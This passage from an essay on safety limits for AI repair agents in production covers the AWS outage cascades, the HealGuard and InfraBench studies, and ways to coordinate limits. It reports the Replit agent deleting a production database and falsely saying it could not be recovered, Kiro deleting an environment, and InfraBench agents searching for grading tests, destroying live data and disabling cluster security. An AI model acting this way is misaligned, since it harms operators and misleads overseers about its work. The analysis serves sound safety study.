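Restoring DynamoDB's addresses didn't end the disruption. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, had lost track of many of its physical machines. The program that manages them tried to re-register them all, but each attempt took so long that it expired and went back in the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, so they limited incoming work and restarted the program's hosts a few at a time.

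EC2 could then start new servers, but their network settings arrived late. A health-check system for load balancers put these servers into service too early, and they failed its checks even though some were healthy. The system removed them, restored them when the next check succeeded, and removed them again. The extra work slowed the health checks. That triggered another automatic mechanism, which moved traffic away from whole zones and took more capacity out of service.

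The connection errors ended after engineers switched off the automatic failover at 9:36 a.m., which brought the healthy machines back. Another repair loop made some data warehouses in AWS's Redshift service unavailable. When the credentials on their servers expired, the loop tried to replace the servers, but EC2 couldn't supply new ones, so the warehouses stayed in a "modifying" state and couldn't answer queries.

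The payment service could fail in a similar way. At 100 payments a minute, each of four replicas handles 25. The repair agent drains replica 4 to investigate a fault, which the enforcer permits because three others are serving. A load balancer then removes replica 3 after a false alarm. The agent and the load balancer have both stayed within their own limits, but the remaining two replicas must now handle 50 payments a minute each, ten more than they can process. They slow down, and the load balancer may remove them too.

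AWS responded by limiting how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed checks move traffic between zones. This would slow the kind of spiral described above, but it does not limit the total that several load balancers, or a load balancer and a repair agent, can remove together.

### Agents with access to production

The best-known case of a language-model agent destroying production data happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin was using a Replit agent to build an app for SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies. SaaStr reports that the agent deleted a production database with records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent then falsely claimed that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin recovered it by hand, according to Fortune (2025).

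The agent was working in the development environment but could also change the live database. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software, but this was only an instruction to the agent, and no enforcer prevented the deletion. Afterwards, Replit began separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback tools and added a mode in which the agent can only plan. Replit now creates a separate production database when a user publishes an app that has data in its development database.

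Separation protects live data from an agent that builds software. A repair agent has to work on the live system, so its operator would need to narrow its permissions instead, for example by letting it change settings but not delete records. The false claim about recovery also shows why operators who rely on undo should test whether a change is reversible rather than ask the agent.

Accounts of the second case conflict. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. According to that report, AWS engineers let the company's coding agent Kiro change a system in December 2025, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. The agent had the same permissions as the engineer using it, and nobody else had to approve the change.

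Amazon blames misconfigured access controls and says any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It describes a brief interruption to one service, Cost Explorer, in one of its 39 regions, and says it received no customer inquiries. It also denies the newspaper's claim that a second event affected AWS. AWS says in a statement quoted by The Decoder that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

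Both accounts of the cause can be right. The agent may have chosen a destructive repair, and a correctly configured role would have prevented it. Amazon told the Financial Times that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The missing limit was either a narrower role or a second person's approval, and Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access.

Limits on an agent's own actions don't cover harm people do by following its advice. Amazon says that in one outage of its retail site, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company updated its internal guidance.

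### Repairs that carry bad data onwards

A repair can also do harm through what the program does afterwards. Suppose the payment program crashes because the exchange rate for an order in yen is missing. An agent sets the rate to 1, which stops the crash. The program then multiplies the price of 10,000 yen by 1 and charges the customer 10,000 dollars, even though the agent never changed the charge directly.

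Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) study repairs of this kind in *Trustworthy Runtime Error Healing in Real-World Repositories*. When a Python program crashes, their system pauses it, and an agent writes code that changes its live data so the program can continue. Their benchmark, HealBench, contains 265 crashes from 18 real software projects. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.6 Terra, got the program to complete the interrupted operation in 38.11% of cases and to pass the relevant test in 28.68%.

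A repair could pass the test and still be unsafe. In a web browser, an agent deleted an unreadable cache file, and the test didn't detect the deletion because it checked only the error message. In Pillow, an image library, an agent can get past a damaged picture by turning on an option to load incomplete files, but that option also turns off some later integrity checks for every other picture.

HealGuard, the safeguard that Tan and colleagues propose, tracks where a repair's changes go. Developers list the operations they want to protect, such as deleting files or running other programs, and name the input that matters for each, such as the path of the file. HealGuard labels every value the repair has changed and any value calculated from a labelled one. If a labelled value reaches a protected input, HealGuard blocks the operation. In the example, the label would pass from the exchange rate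 to the total, and HealGuard would block the charge if the shop had protected the charge amount.

HealGuard analyses the program's code to find such paths before the program resumes. If the analysis can't determine whether one exists, for example because a value passes through an outside library, the program resumes and HealGuard checks each protected operation just before it runs. It blocks any operation it can't show to be independent of the repair.

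The table compares the full method with the code analysis alone. Tan and colleagues built the first set of cases from templates. The second set is 265 recorded runs of one agent, which people reviewed by hand.

| Cases | Method | Unsafe cases missed | Safe cases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Code analysis only | 165 of 342 | 12 of 342 (3.5%) |
| Constructed | Full HealGuard | 0 of 342 | 234 of 342 (68.4%) |
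| Hand-reviewed | Code analysis only | 10 of 17 | 16 of 248 (6.5%) |
| Hand-reviewed | Full HealGuard | 0 of 17 | 49 of 248 (19.8%) |

The full method missed no unsafe cases in either set, but the evidence is weaker than a score of 342 out of 342 might seem. The constructed cases come from only 62 points where a repair took place, and their labels are provisional. Finding no misses among the 17 unsafe cases in the other set is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 16%. Tan and colleagues ran the checks on saved records, so they haven't shown that HealGuard would stop an operation in a live program.

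They consider the false alarms acceptable because a blocked repair usually just means the program fails with its original error. That is reasonable when the alternative is a $10,000 charge, but less so if the crash would end every payment in progress on that replica. Only 17 of the 66 blocks in the hand-reviewed cases were correct. Engineers who saw about three false alarms for every real one might start to ignore the alarms or turn the guard off.

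HealGuard also leaves part of the original problem unsolved, because developers still have to list the protected operations. It tracks where data goes but doesn't track which decisions depend on that data. Suppose a repair sets "fraud check passed" to true, and the program then charges the correct amount. The amount carries no label, so HealGuard would allow the charge unless the developers had also protected the fraud check's result.

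### Damage after the check has ended

A repair can look good at first and cause problems later. An agent might turn on detailed logging to diagnose replica 4 and never turn it off. If the replica has 60 gigabytes of free disk space and the logs use one gigabyte an hour, a check an hour after the repair will find 59 gigabytes free, but the disk will be full about two and a half days later.

*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests for problems of this kind with 12 tasks, such as repairing a storage cluster or recovering a database. Gao and colleagues gave 18 combinations of agent software and language model three attempts at each task. Agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked and 80.9% of those on whether the repair would last, for example through a restart. They passed only 38.9% of the checks on whether they had cleaned up after themselves. All the clean-up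 checks came from two tasks, so the 38.9% figure may not apply elsewhere. In one of those tasks, which was based on a real incident, agents almost always left the incident marked as open.

Gao and colleagues also used a language model to review the agents' logs for dangerous commands. It flagged 27 of 16,511 commands. In 22 of these, an agent was looking for the tests that would grade it. Three destroyed data, including live data in a distributed database, and two turned off a security feature across a whole cluster because it was blocking one program. The other commands can't be assumed safe, because Gao and colleagues kept no complete record of what the model had cleared.

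Reviewing an agent's commands and checking the results find different problems. A command that changes a network setting until the next restart looks harmless in a log, and only a restart shows that the repair was temporary. But a check of the final state may not reveal that the agent deleted data nobody thought to test.

In one InfraBench task, even inspecting the system could cause damage. A database's latest changes existed only in a separate log, and opening the database before copying that log could destroy them. The agent made this mistake at least once in 13 of the 18 combinations. A limit that restricted only commands meant to change something would have allowed the agent to open the database.

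### Would stricter limits have helped?

An operator could forbid every action that isn't on an approved list. A list without deletion would have prevented the Replit deletion and, if the Financial Times is right, the one by Kiro. An approved list wouldn't have prevented the DynamoDB outage, because applying plans and deleting old ones were the Enactors' normal work. Approved actions can also do harm by themselves, as 24% of simulated repairs did through Bindschaedler's seven action types. HealGuard shows the drawback of going further and blocking whatever can't be proved safe.

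Limits on outcomes can stop harm without anyone foreseeing its cause. The shop could stop any repair during which fewer than 95% of payments succeed. This would have caught the overload on a busy evening, which the count of replicas missed. But some payments will fail before the rate drops below the limit, and stopping the agent after it has deleted a database is too late. Some outcomes can be calculated beforehand, such as how many addresses a change will leave in a DNS record, but for most repairs that would require a model that nobody has for an unfamiliar fault. An outcome limit also covers only what the shop measures, so a repair could keep the success rate above 95% while causing every customer to be charged twice.

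Incidents reveal limits that nobody thought of, and AWS, Amazon and Replit all added some after theirs. An operator can estimate how much harm the new limits will miss. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed a rule that the chance of the next incident being of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of incidents. Suppose the shop has recorded 20 harmful repairs, with four kinds of harm occurring three times each and eight kinds occurring once. Even if new limits stop all 12 kinds, about 8 in 20 of the harmful repairs that would otherwise have happened will still get through. The estimate assumes that the mix of repairs stays the same, which may not hold for an agent whose rewards push it towards whatever the rules still allow.

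Coordinating repair loops would deal with harm that no single loop can detect. The shop could create one token and require the agent, the load balancer and any other program to hold it before taking a replica out of service. The token would have to expire after, say, two minutes, or a program that crashed while holding it would block every repair. Suppose the agent takes the token and waits three minutes for its language model to respond. After the token expires, the load balancer takes it and removes replica 3. If the agent then drains replica 4 without checking that it still holds the token, it repeats the slow Enactor's mistake of acting on an outdated check.

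Engineers can prevent this by numbering the token each time a program takes it, and having one central component carry out all removals and reject any request with an old number. But then no program can remove a faulty replica while that component is down. AWS had reason to avoid such a dependency, and ran three independent Enactors so that updates could continue if one failed. Each update to an endpoint was a transaction that two Enactors couldn't carry out at once, but this coordination didn't extend to the clean-up.

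The token also works only for programs the shop controls. If the shop rents its servers, the cloud provider may replace the machine running replica 1 while the agent is restarting replica 4.
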